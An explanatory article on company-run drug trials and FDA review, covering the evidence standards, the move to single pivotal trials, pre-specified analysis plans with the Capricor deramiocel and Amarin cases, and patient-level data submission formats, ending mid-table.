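# Company-run drug trials and the FDA's reanalysis of patient-level data

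## Why companies run the trials and the FDA reviews them

In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. It does this mainly through clinical trials, in which patients take the drug and doctors record what happens to them. The company is the trial's *sponsor*, which means it pays for the trial, runs it and is legally responsible for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, seldom tests drugs in patients itself. Its physicians and statisticians review what the sponsor submits and often recalculate the main results from patient-level data, which are the records of individual patients rather than averages and totals.

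Companies run the trials of their own drugs, so the evidence comes from the party that gains most from a good result. Much of American drug regulation exists to manage this conflict of interest.

### From first tests to a decision

Under section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 355), nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The sponsor therefore bears the burden of proof. If the evidence is thin or ambiguous, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA does not have to prove that it fails.

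Before giving the drug to people, the sponsor sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and the trial's design. The trial may start 30 days later unless the agency orders a clinical hold, for instance because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants. The sponsor recruits doctors as *investigators*, and each signs an agreement to supervise the patients who receive the drug. Many sponsors also hire contract research organizations, firms that run trials for a fee.

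When the trials are over, the sponsor files a new drug application with full reports of the studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. By law, the FDA has 180 days, or longer if both sides agree, to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. In practice, the FDA usually turns a drug down with a *complete response letter*, which lists the defects and often suggests a remedy. Summit Therapeutics received one for its lung cancer drug ivonescimab, according to the BioSpace opinion article *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design*. FDA staff found the delay in tumor growth modest compared with the added toxicity. They saw no statistically significant gain in survival, and 93% of the events behind the main result had occurred in China. They recommended a new trial in several regions, which Summit would have to pay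 for.

### The parts of a trial

In a hypothetical trial, a company enrolls 1,000 patients to test a new asthma tablet. Half get the tablet and half get a placebo, an inactive tablet that looks the same.

*Randomization* means that chance decides who gets which treatment. A computer makes the assignments, so doctors can't steer healthier patients toward the new tablet. *Blinding* means hiding the assignments from patients and, in a double-blind trial, from their doctors too, so that doctors can't be quicker to send placebo patients to hospital. An *endpoint* is an outcome that the trial measures. The primary endpoint determines whether the trial succeeds, and here it is whether a patient enters hospital with an asthma attack within a year.

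The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the trial if the drug did nothing. If 100 of the 500 placebo patients are hospitalized, compared with 70 of the 500 on the tablet, the p-value is about 0.012, so an ineffective tablet would show a gap at least that wide in about 12 out of 1,000 trials. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

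An *intention-to-treat analysis* counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stop treatment. If 40 of 500 tablet patients quit because the tablet upsets their stomachs, they still count as tablet patients. Suppose 15 of those 40 went to hospital. Leaving out all 40 would lower the tablet group's hospital rate from 14% (70 of 500) to 12% (55 of 460) and bring the p-value below 0.001, even though every record is still true. The comparison would be unfair because the people who quit were sicker than the rest, and the placebo group still contains patients like them. This is one reason sponsors have to write down their analysis plan before anyone knows the results.

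### "Substantial evidence"

A 1906 federal law required little more than accurate drug labels, and a 1938 law added a safety requirement, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026). The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 added an effectiveness requirement. According to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, the amendments directed the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval for any drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of effectiveness.

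Section 505(d) defines "substantial evidence" as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which those experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug will do what its label claims. The definition requires the experts to have relevant training but does not restrict who pays them. Section 505 also requires extra patent paperwork from applicants that rely on studies not conducted "by or for the applicant" and to which they hold no rights. This suggests that Congress considered company-run trials the ordinary case.

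Under FDA regulations, an "adequate and well-controlled" trial needs a suitable control group, a fair method of assigning patients to groups, measures against bias, a reliable endpoint and a sound analysis. These requirements are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The FDA generally holds biological products such as vaccines to the same standard, though it licenses them under a different statute. How much evidence is enough remains largely a matter of judgment. Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues (2022) describe the agency's discretion as broad and its standards as loosening over time in *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*.

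### From two trials to one

For decades the FDA generally took the definition to call for two adequate and well-controlled trials. The statistical reason is that a second trial makes it much less likely that an ineffective drug passes by chance. A drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold of 0.05, because that threshold covers errors in both directions and only half of them favor the drug. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%.

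Given those odds, the share of passing drugs that are useless depends on how many of the drugs tested work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs work and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. After one trial each, 90 working drugs pass, along with about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so about one in five drugs that pass is useless. If each drug must pass two trials, 81 working drugs pass and fewer than one useless one does. If half of the 1,000 drugs work, under 3% of those that pass a single trial are useless.

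In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on a related disease, on similar drugs or on the drug's mechanism. The agency used this option unevenly, most often for cancer drugs. In February 2026 its commissioner and the head of its biologics center announced that one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default (Prasad and Makary 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). A pivotal trial is one meant to supply the main evidence for approval. They kept the right to require more, for example when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measured only a short-term outcome.

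Their main argument is in effect about the share of tested drugs that don't work. Two trials made sense, they wrote, when developers tested substances with little idea of how they worked, but modern biology gives other grounds for confidence. They added that four trials can mislead as easily as one if the control group gets substandard treatment or the company devises the statistics after the fact. A single pivotal trial may also cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

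The point about design is right, but it is a reason to want better trials rather than fewer. The biological argument depends on the biology being right. Prasad and Makary illustrate it with imatinib, a leukemia drug with an effect so large that it shows up in national mortality figures. Drugs like that least need a second trial. The need is harder to judge for drugs with a plausible mechanism and a modest effect.

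BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) treated the FDA's announcement as a new name for existing practice and the promised "surge" in drug development as unlikely. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior FDA officials said they were concerned about how the agency's leaders had developed and announced the policy.

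Makary left the FDA in May 2026, two weeks after Prasad, according to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*. The policy continued without them, and in June the agency issued the draft guidance mentioned above, as part of a wider push to speed up American trials (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026)). The draft is not binding, and it is stricter in tone than the February article. A sponsor with one trial always needs confirmatory evidence. In general, either that evidence must be strong, normally from controlled trials in a related disease or of related drugs, or the trial itself must be "highly persuasive". Such a trial would typically measure something like death or irreversible harm, lose track of few patients and show consistent results across subgroups. Where there was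 little prior reason to expect the drug to work, the usual 2.5% threshold may not be strict enough, for the same reason as in the dud arithmetic above. In the notice announcing the draft, the FDA said it had removed an earlier passage on when one trial could be the equivalent of two, because the passage may have caused confusion.

### What approvals rested on before the change

Narayan and colleagues (*PLOS ONE*, August 2026) reviewed every novel drug that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. They counted the trials behind each approval and took the sponsors and dates of all 6,763 linked studies from ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry. The share of drugs with three or more trials behind them fell from 59.1% in 2016 to 11.8% in 2021 and 5.6% in 2024. Drugs approved on a single trial made up 76.5% of the total in 2021 and 69.4% in 2024.

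These shares are more trustworthy than the paper's averages, which fall from 3.41 trials per approval in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. The averages probably give extra weight to drugs with many registered studies. One diabetes drug with nine trials raised the 2023 average from 1.85 to 2.49. In a plain average, that could happen only if the FDA had approved about eleven drugs that year, and it approved 46 in 2017.

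Other counts show the same trend, so its direction is not in much doubt. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, which compares 273 drugs from three periods between 1995 and 2017, found fewer pivotal trials in later years. In *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, Kaplan, Koong and Irvin (2023) found that 19 of that year's 46 approvals relied on a single trial. So the two-trial norm had mostly disappeared before anyone announced its end. Narayan and colleagues say they cannot explain the trend or tell whether patients are worse off.

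They also report that industry's share of the registered studies rose from 44.6% for drugs approved in 2016 to 80.4% for those approved in 2024. These figures cover every registered study of a drug, including academic studies that played no part in its approval. There had been more time for academics to study the drugs approved earlier, which may explain some of the rise.

### Where a sponsor can tilt the result

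A sponsor that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a trial can sell the drug if the FDA approves it, but recovers little if it does not. Its managers and shareholders therefore want approval, and contractors who hope to be hired again have a less direct interest in it. This can bias a trial even without fraud, because a trial involves hundreds of choices and the people making them would like the drug to work.

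| Stage | What a sponsor could do | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose a weak comparison drug, a flattering endpoint or unusually healthy patients | Meetings with the FDA before the trial, with any agreement on design put in writing |
| Assignment | Steer promising patients toward the drug | Randomization |
| Conduct | Judge outcomes generously, or record them falsely | Blinding; FDA inspections of trial sites |
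| Analysis | Drop patients or switch endpoints after seeing the results | A plan fixed in advance; intention-to-treat analysis; the reviewers' own reanalysis |
| Submission | Leave out the trials that failed | The legal duty to submit full reports; public registration of trials |
| After approval | Let a follow-up study drag on | FDA deadlines and the power to withdraw approval |

The checks in the middle of the table are the strongest, and those on trial design and follow-up studies are weaker. Prasad and Makary acknowledge that critics have faulted the FDA for letting companies test new drugs against control drugs that Americans no longer use. An analysis in KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* found that almost 600 follow-up studies, about a third of those under way, were behind schedule. Companies can keep selling a drug while its study is late. Aaron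 Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who studies such delays, told KFF's reporters that less testing before approval would put more pressure on the follow-up system. Public reporting is also weak. Companies have a year to post a trial's results, but the average delay for randomized trials reached 1,226 days in 2020. Narayan and colleagues note that by 2021 the FDA had sent four notices of noncompliance and collected no fines.

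Narayan and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2017 Cochrane review, that found industry-sponsored trials favor the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. This is consistent with bias but doesn't prove it, because a company that drops its weak candidates early will also get favorable results more often, even if none of its trials is biased.

### Should someone else run the trials?

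One argument for leaving sponsors in charge is that someone has to pay for each trial. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, took part in only a few percent of the studies that Narayan and colleagues counted. The sponsor also knows the drug best, because it made the drug, chose the dose and saw the early failures. Having the sponsor run the trial makes one identifiable party responsible for the patients' safety and the truth of the records, and the FDA can withdraw approval if an application contains an untrue statement of a material fact. A company spending its own money also has a reason to abandon a drug that looks hopeless, and many drugs are abandoned before they reach a reviewer.

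The case for independent testing starts with the top row of the table. Reviewers with every patient's record can redo the calculations, but they cannot go back and give the control group a better drug. They can refuse approval, but that means rejecting a treatment that may well work, after patients have given years to the trial. An independent tester would design the trial without a stake in the result. As a less drastic step than taking trials away from companies, Narayan and colleagues suggest independently replicating industry trials or requiring applications to include some data from trials with other funders. Either would cost public money or slow approvals. The old two-trial norm at least required the result to appear twice, though the same company could run both trials.

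## Fixing the analysis before the results are known

A second trial helps protect patients from useless drugs that pass the first by chance, because a useless drug rarely passes twice. Settling the analysis in advance gives some of the same protection and costs almost nothing. Before anyone can know which tests the drug would pass, the company names the one that will decide whether the trial succeeded.

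### Why the order matters

Suppose a drug does nothing. A single test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. If the company runs k independent tests, the chance that all of them find no effect is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k.

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
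| 50 | 92% |

Some of these flukes would make the drug look harmful. The chance of at least one fluke in the drug's favor is about 22% for ten tests, compared with 2.5% for one.

A company that chose its test before seeing the results can submit the same tables as a company that ran ten tests and reported the best one. The first company's result is much better evidence, but a reviewer can't tell the two apart without a dated document that shows what the company planned to do.

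The ten tests could all be of the same outcome. An analyst has to decide how to fill in missing results, which patients to include, which statistical model to use and what to count as a patient's starting score. With two reasonable options for each decision, there are 16 ways to analyze a single outcome. These analyses overlap heavily, so the risk of at least one false positive is lower than the 56% the formula gives for 16 independent tests, but it is still above 5%.

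HOPE-2, a small trial by the biotechnology company Capricor Therapeutics, is a real example. It tested deramiocel, an infusion of cells grown from donor hearts, in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal genetic disease that wastes the muscles and almost always affects boys. Capricor planned to enroll 84 patients but stopped at 20, then examined more than 50 secondary and exploratory endpoints. The FDA (2026) reanalyzed the 26 that concerned the heart and found three with p-values below 0.05. If the 26 had been independent, chance alone would have produced three or more such results about one time in seven. They were not independent, because two of the three were the same volume measurement with and without an adjustment for body size.

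### What the plan contains

The *protocol* describes how the company will run the trial and outlines the main analysis. The *statistical analysis plan* gives the technical details. The standard guide to both is *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), known as ICH E9. It was issued by the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common rules.

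The plan starts with the primary endpoint, specifying what the trial measures, when, and with which statistical model. In HOPE-3, Capricor's larger follow-up to HOPE-2, the primary endpoint was the change over 12 months in a 42-point score of arm and hand function. Capricor calculated that 68 patients would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting a 1.5-point advantage over placebo.

The plan also defines which patients the analysis includes. Capricor's first plan for HOPE-3 left patients with the strongest arms out of the main analysis. Excluding them is fair as long as the company decides to do so in advance, because the treatment can't affect arm strength at the start of the trial. Leaving out people who quit is unfair, as the asthma example showed.

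Some data always go missing. HOPE-3's first plan assumed that missing results were "missing at random", meaning roughly that patients with missing results would have done as well as similar patients whose results were known. If patients drop out because they are getting worse, this assumption makes whichever group loses more of them look better than it should. Sponsors therefore usually add *sensitivity analyses*, which repeat the calculation under more pessimistic assumptions.

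Long trials often include interim looks, in which an independent committee checks the results early and can stop the trial. Each look adds a chance of a false positive, and five looks at the 5% level raise the overall false positive rate to about 14%. A common remedy is to make the early threshold very strict. With one look halfway through, the trial might need a p-value below 0.003 to stop early, which leaves a threshold of about 0.049 at the end.

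If a trial has several endpoints that matter, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% by their number. With ten endpoints, each test must reach a p-value of 0.005, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive just under 5%. Companies often prefer to test the endpoints in a fixed order, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. Results further down the list can at most suggest what to test in another trial. The FDA treated all of HOPE-2's heart results as exploratory because the primary endpoint had failed.

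### Estimands

In 2019 the ICH added a supplement, E9(R1), that asks sponsors to define the *estimand*, the exact treatment effect that the trial is meant to estimate. The older guideline had left this vague, so two statisticians could analyze the same endpoint correctly and get different answers because they were answering different questions. The definition of an estimand covers the treatments, the patients, the endpoint, the summary measure (such as a difference in averages) and the handling of *intercurrent events*, such as switching drugs or dying, which occur after treatment starts and change what the endpoint means.

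In the hypothetical asthma trial, 70 of 500 tablet patients and 100 of 500 placebo patients went to hospital. Suppose another 20 tablet patients and 60 placebo patients avoided hospital by taking a course of steroids. If the company ignores the steroids, the rates are 14% and 20%, a gap of 6 points. ICH calls this the treatment policy strategy, which is close to a plain intention-to-treat analysis. If the company uses a composite strategy and also counts needing steroids as a failure, the rates are 18% and 32%, a gap of 14 points. A hypothetical strategy estimates how many patients would have gone to hospital if steroids had not been available, which requires a statistical model and some guesswork.

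All of these questions are sensible, but a company that chooses among them after seeing the results will be tempted to choose the one that shows the largest difference between the treatment groups.

### From protocol to unblinding

The sponsor writes the protocol first and the analysis plan before or soon after the first patients enroll. It can revise both while the trial runs. After the last patient's last visit, staff collect missing forms and correct errors without knowing who received which treatment. The sponsor then signs the final plan and locks the database so that nobody can change the records. It unblinds the trial and runs the analysis only after these steps.

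ICH E9 allows a sponsor to update its analysis plan after reviewing the blinded data, provided that it finalizes the plan before breaking the blind and records both dates. If the update alters a main feature of the protocol, the sponsor must amend the protocol too. A late change is therefore not misconduct in itself. Much depends on whether the people who made it could have guessed the results, for instance from side effects that reveal who received the drug.

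Analysis choices made after the results are known can determine a trial's outcome. The dispute over the Anturane heart trial was about which deaths to count, and the results for the drug Tavneos changed before the FDA saw them.

### Getting the FDA's agreement in advance

A sponsor that wants more certainty can ask for a *special protocol assessment*, a written agreement with the FDA on a trial's design and planned analysis. The procedure covers any trial meant to supply the main evidence of effectiveness, as well as some laboratory and animal studies, such as tests of how long a drug keeps and long-term cancer tests in animals. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to apply at least 90 days before the study begins, and it aims to reply within 45 days. If it objects, the sponsor can revise the protocol and resubmit it.

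Once testing has begun, section 505(b)(5) of the drug law allows changes to the agreement only if the sponsor consents in writing or the director of the reviewing division decides that "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug" has emerged since testing began. The director must put that decision in writing and offer the sponsor a meeting. Under the guidance, the FDA is also no longer bound if the sponsor departs from the agreed protocol or gave the agency false or incomplete information. The agreement covers the trial's design, so the FDA can still conclude that the drug failed or that the company ran the trial badly.

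Amarin, the maker of the purified fish-oil drug Vascepa, lost an agreement in this way. A federal court recounted the dispute in *Amarin Pharma v. FDA* (2015), a related case about what the company could tell doctors. The agreement covered ANCHOR, a 12-week trial in about 700 people who took statins and still had high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. The endpoint was the change in triglycerides, chosen in the hope that lowering them would prevent heart attacks. Vascepa met the endpoint. But after ANCHOR began, large trials found that adding other triglyceride-lowering drugs to statins did not clearly prevent heart attacks. In October 2013 an advisory committee voted 9–2 against approving the new use before a trial of heart attacks and strokes was complete. The FDA rescinded the agreement two weeks later, citing a substantial scientific issue, and Amarin's appeals within the agency failed.

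Results from the larger trial, REDUCE-IT, came out in 2018. Among 8,179 patients, Vascepa cut heart attacks, strokes and related events by about a quarter, and the FDA approved it for that purpose in December 2019. Amarin could fairly say that patients had waited six years for a useful drug. But the benefit did not seem to depend on how far a patient's triglycerides fell, so the FDA was probably right to doubt that lower triglycerides could be used as a stand-in for fewer heart attacks. Some researchers also suspect that the mineral oil in the placebo capsules harmed the control group and made the drug look better than it is.

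### Capricor's changing plan

Capricor seems to have had no special protocol assessment for HOPE-3, since the regulatory history in the FDA's briefing document lists none. The trial compared deramiocel with placebo in 106 patients. The main secondary endpoint was *ejection fraction*, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat.

| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
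| June 2022 | First patient visit | |
| July 2022 | Plan 1.1 | Primary endpoint: change in arm score, in points |
| December 2023 | Plan 1.7 | Same endpoint; patients who die or quit because of side effects get the worst observed score |
| June 2025 | Last visit of the blinded phase | |
| September 2025 | Plan 2.0 | Primary endpoint becomes *percent* change in arm score |
| November 24, 2025 | Plan 3.0 | New starting score; data after use of a prohibited medicine dropped; ejection fraction analyzed by rank |
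| November 25, 2025 | Database lock and unblinding | |
| February 2026 | Trial report | Further terms added to both statistical models |

Switching from points to percentages can greatly change how much a patient's decline counts. A boy who falls from 36 points to 34 loses 5.6% of his score, while one who falls from 14 to 12 loses 14.3%, so the same two-point loss counts more than twice as much for the second boy. Ranking the heart results required a scan at both the start and the end of the trial, which excluded 23 of the 106 patients.

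The FDA used plan 1.1 and found no statistically significant benefit on either endpoint. Capricor used plan 3.0 and said in a March 2026 press release that the trial had met its primary endpoint and every secondary endpoint covered by its correction for multiple testing (Capricor, 2026).

In BioSpace's *Capricor CEO says FDA never gave DMD cell therapy a ‘fair shake’*, Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, argued that plan 1.1 was the wrong benchmark because it was an unsigned internal draft that became obsolete when the company added a second group of patients. The FDA did have to add a term for that group to its own model. Capricor also finished plan 3.0 one day before unblinding, which met ICH E9's requirement that the plan be finished before then.

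These arguments do not justify the percentage endpoint, because every plan and protocol before the last patient's visit measured the change in points. The FDA also had reason to think that people could have guessed who received the drug. Hypersensitivity reactions affected 42% of deramiocel patients and 15% of placebo patients. By the time Capricor wrote plans 2.0 and 3.0, patients who had finished the blinded phase were moving on to open treatment with deramiocel. Capricor's own staff wrote those two plans, although its blinding procedure assigned that job to an outside firm. None of this proves that anyone guessed the results. The extra terms in the final report are harder to defend, because they departed from plan 3.0 and Capricor did not submit the changes to the FDA before it reapplied. One term adjusted for patients whose disease progresses slowly. Plan 1.7 had included a similar adjustment,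 but only one deramiocel patient was in that category, so Capricor should have dropped the term under its own rule.

On July 29, 2026, the FDA's advisory committee voted 9–3 that HOPE-3 did not provide substantial evidence that deramiocel treats Duchenne heart disease. Members who voted no worried about how stable the statistical results were, according to NeurologyLive (2026). FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (2026) pointed out that the FDA never asked the committee to vote on the drug's effect on skeletal muscle, although arm function was the primary endpoint. But Capricor had applied for approval in heart disease, where its evidence was weaker. In one long-term study the FDA cited, ejection fraction in Duchenne patients fell by about one point a year, while HOPE-3's two scan readers differed by about three points on average on the same scan.

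Capricor then asked for approval to treat arm weakness instead, which moved the FDA's deadline from August to November. On November 20 the agency rejected deramiocel for the second time. In a rare public statement, it cited unauthorized changes to the analysis plan, breaches of blinding and data problems that no later analysis could repair, and it recommended a new randomized trial. Marbán replied that an audit commissioned by Capricor had found the data untouched. She also asked why the FDA had convened a committee if it distrusted the data. This may be partly because the FDA's inspections were still under way when it wrote the July briefing.

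On December 1 Marbán told investors that Capricor was hiring a law firm to investigate and might use the FDA's formal dispute process, according to BioSpace's *Capricor CEO vows to ‘keep going’ after second rejection*. She also said the FDA had admitted that its statement wrongly mentioned a letter it had never sent to the company. She attributed the difference between the two sides' results mainly to the choice of analysis plan and the handling of two placebo patients.

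### When the FDA departs from the plan

The FDA itself has also relied on unplanned analyses. The Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits the FDA, examined *accelerated approvals*. The FDA grants these to drugs for serious diseases based on a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumor shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

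HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) covered 24 of the 278 drugs that the FDA's main drug center had given accelerated approval by the end of 2021. Three of them raised concerns, and for two of these the FDA had evaluated analyses outside the company's original plan. The sample can't show how common this is, because investigators picked ten of the drugs after hearing concerns about them and the other 14 at random.

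The sponsor of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, stopped two identical trials early because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. In the final data, the drug had slowed mental decline in one trial but not in the other. The FDA then ran a new analysis of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain, and approved the drug because it reduced them. The FDA's statistical reviewer objected that the company had designed the trials to test mental decline.

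The other was eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne. The company had sought approval based on patients' mobility. The FDA decided that this was not feasible and steered the company toward dystrophin, the protein that Duchenne patients lack. It then asked for further analyses because it found the first dystrophin data unreliable.

Later events give some support to both sides. The sponsor stopped selling aducanumab in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial. But lecanemab, which clears the same plaques, slowed decline in a confirmatory trial, so plaque was a more reasonable marker than the critics allowed. That result is only weak evidence about whether aducanumab itself worked. Eteplirsen's confirmatory trial was due in 2021 and had not finished when the HHS inspector general reported. Meanwhile, the FDA approved three similar drugs based on the marker used for eteplirsen, and a reviewer of one of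 them felt bound by the earlier decisions despite doubting the evidence. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must give advice, but the FDA declined.

### How much flexibility rare diseases need

The argument for flexibility is serious. Duchenne affects about 15,000 Americans, by Capricor's count, and most boys who have it stop walking by 12 or 13. Marbán estimates that a new trial would take about four years, longer than many of these boys can wait. Companies designing a trial for a rare disease also know less about its normal course, so they may learn halfway through that they chose a poor endpoint. The head of the FDA's drug center made a version of this argument when he approved eteplirsen over his review team's objections and called for "the greatest flexibility possible" under the law.

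Accepting weaker evidence is different from being flexible about which analysis counts, though. If the FDA accepted a p-value of 0.10 for a rare disease, everyone would know that a useless drug had a 5% chance of passing a trial, but nobody knows that chance when a company chooses its analysis after seeing the results. Small trials make this worse, because a few patients can change the result. By Marbán's own account, two placebo patients were part of the reason Capricor and the FDA disagreed.

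Rarity was not clearly the obstacle in HOPE-3 either. Capricor had calculated that it needed 68 patients, and it enrolled 106. In the same weeks, the FDA showed that it would be flexible about a different kind of weakness. Its staff called the main trial of Replimune's melanoma drug uninterpretable, because patients had taken the drug together with an approved one and nobody could separate the two effects. The same advisory committee backed the drug 10–3 the day after it voted against Capricor, and the FDA approved it in August, as BioSpace reported.

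## How patient records are formatted and submitted

To apply plan 1.1 to HOPE-3, the FDA's reviewers needed each patient's arm scores and heart measurements in files their software could read. The agency has a legal right to such records, and for newer trials it also sets their format.

In an invented example, a company tests a heart drug against placebo in 4,000 people, half in each group. The primary endpoint is the time until a patient first has a heart attack, has a stroke or dies of heart disease. Patient 1047, at trial site 012, joins the placebo group on March 3, 2025. On September 14 she has a heart attack and spends four days in hospital, but she recovers and stays in the trial. In the company's results table, she is one of 240 placebo patients who had an event.

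### What the FDA is entitled to see

A nurse at site 012 enters the heart attack on patient 1047's *case report form*, the paper or electronic form that holds one patient's data. The company later compiles these forms into *tabulations*, tables with data on every patient. eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* (21 CFR 314.50) lists what the company must then send to the FDA.

The company must send tabulations from every adequate and well-controlled trial and from the earliest studies in people, plus the safety data from its other clinical studies. It must also send the case report forms of all patients who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event, including patients on placebo and those whose illness was unrelated to the drug. For other patients, the FDA gets the tabulated data but does not automatically get the forms. The director of the reviewing division can request those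 forms and any other records needed for a proper review. If the company takes more than 30 days to answer, the FDA may extend its own review deadline.

The company must also report controlled trials that it abandoned, sending the FDA at least the protocol and a brief account of the results. If it relies on another firm's trial with that firm's permission, it must give the FDA access to the trial's raw data.

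The company and the FDA can agree in advance to omit tabulations that are irrelevant, and the FDA does not routinely ask for other patient data from uncontrolled studies. The FDA's right to patient data is still unusually broad. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency has not routinely asked for patient-level files.

### When standard formats became compulsory

The regulation dates from 1985 and still lets companies get folders from the FDA for binding paper copies. Section 745A(a) of the drug law now lets the FDA require electronic files and specify their format. Unlike most FDA guidance, the agency's format guidance under this section is binding, as it notes in FDA's *Study Data Standards Resources*. The Data Standards Catalog lists the accepted formats, with their versions and starting dates. The FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025), which is not binding, gives practical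 instructions. The agency revises the guide at least twice a year and released a newer edition, FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026), in June.

In December 2014, the FDA gave companies two years' notice that it would require standard data files, according to Cytel's *New FDA Data Submission Requirements and Substantial Changes* (2024). The requirement covers clinical trials that started after December 17, 2016. A trial starts when the first patient who goes on to enroll signs the consent form. A five-year trial that began shortly before that date could therefore reach the FDA in 2022 without standard files. For the main animal toxicity studies, the drug center set the same 2016 date for approval applications and a date one year later for applications to begin human trials. The biologics center began requiring standard files for these studies in March 2023.

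The FDA can reject a submission at two points. Companies send applications through an online gateway in a standard folder structure called the *electronic common technical document*. Software at the gateway checks that the study has a valid index of its files, then reads the study's start date from a small file called the trial summary. If the study started after the deadline, the software also checks that the required datasets are present and correctly labeled. A serious error stops the submission before any reviewer sees it. The FDA began enforcing these checks on study data in September 2021, according to Premier Research, a contract research firm.

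In *Study Data for Submission to CDER and CBER*, the FDA warns that it may refuse to file an application whose study data do not follow the Catalog, even if the application passed the gateway. Refusal to file means the agency will not begin a full review.

The FDA's gateway check is a weak test of data quality. It would accept a dataset in which a patient's heart attack had the wrong date or no date, and it relies on a trial start date that the company supplies.

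Figures on how often companies fail to meet the formatting requirements are scarce. The drug center received 429,879 submissions of all kinds in the year to September 2025. According to the FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026), 84% used the standard folder structure, 15.5% came in other electronic forms and 0.5% came on paper. Compliance was nearly 100% among the application types that must use the structure. At the biologics center, 76% of submissions used it, but the total includes submissions that are exempt from the rule.

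These percentages describe the folders and give little information about the data inside them. The assessment has no figure for submissions that failed the study data checks, or for applications that the FDA refused to file as a result. The closest thing to a measure is the FDA's remark in its conformance guide that mistakes in patient identifiers are common and often force companies to resubmit their data.

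### What a company sends

Companies format patient records mainly with two file models from the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a nonprofit that writes data standards for medical research. The *Study Data Tabulation Model* (SDTM) covers data as the trial sites collected them, and the *Analysis Data Model* (ADaM) covers data that statisticians have prepared for analysis.

| Item | Contents |
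|---|---|
| Annotated case report form | A blank form on which each question carries the name of the SDTM column that stores the answer |
| SDTM datasets | One file per topic, such as demographics (DM), adverse events (AE) or laboratory results (LB) |
| ADaM datasets | One file with a single row per patient (ADSL), and others built for particular analyses |
| Define file (define.xml) | The meaning and source of each column, and the rule for calculating it |
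| Two reviewer's guides | Plain-language notes on the SDTM and ADaM files, including known departures from the standard |
| Programs | The code that created the ADaM files and the main effectiveness tables and figures |

Reviewers need both SDTM and ADaM datasets because SDTM avoids repetition. The SDTM adverse event file has no column for treatment, sex or age, so it must be merged with the demographics file before anyone can compare side effects between the two treatment groups. In an ADaM file, these data are already merged. Companies should build ADaM files from the SDTM files so that anyone with the SDTM files can repeat the work.

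Companies must submit all the datasets in SAS Transport version 5 format, or XPT, which the SAS Institute, a statistical software company, created decades ago. Labels can have at most 40 characters and column names at most eight, which is why the column for an adverse event's start date is called AESTDTC. The FDA also advises companies to use only basic English characters, since accented letters and other scripts can come out garbled or cut short. Companies must split any dataset larger than five gigabytes and submit both the pieces and the whole.

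The likely successor to XPT is Dataset-JSON, a CDISC format based on JSON, the text format that websites use to exchange data. In 2025 industry volunteers sent the FDA data from five clinical and three animal or laboratory studies in three versions: the original XPT files, JSON copies, and XPT files converted back from the JSON. The FDA concluded that the new format "does not demonstrate superiority over existing processes" and that adopting it too soon could slow reviewers down.

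This was a reasonable test of whether data stay intact in transfer, but a poor test of what JSON could add, because the files started out as XPT and had already been subject to that format's limits on names and text. The FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program Action Plan* (2026), dated June 26, lists development and testing as in progress and adoption as pending, and reports nothing new for the quarter. Companies therefore still send XPT.

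### One heart attack, from form to table

Patient 1047's heart attack passes through five records on its way to the results table.

| Record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Case report form | "Heart attack", September 14, 2025; serious: yes; hospitalized: yes |
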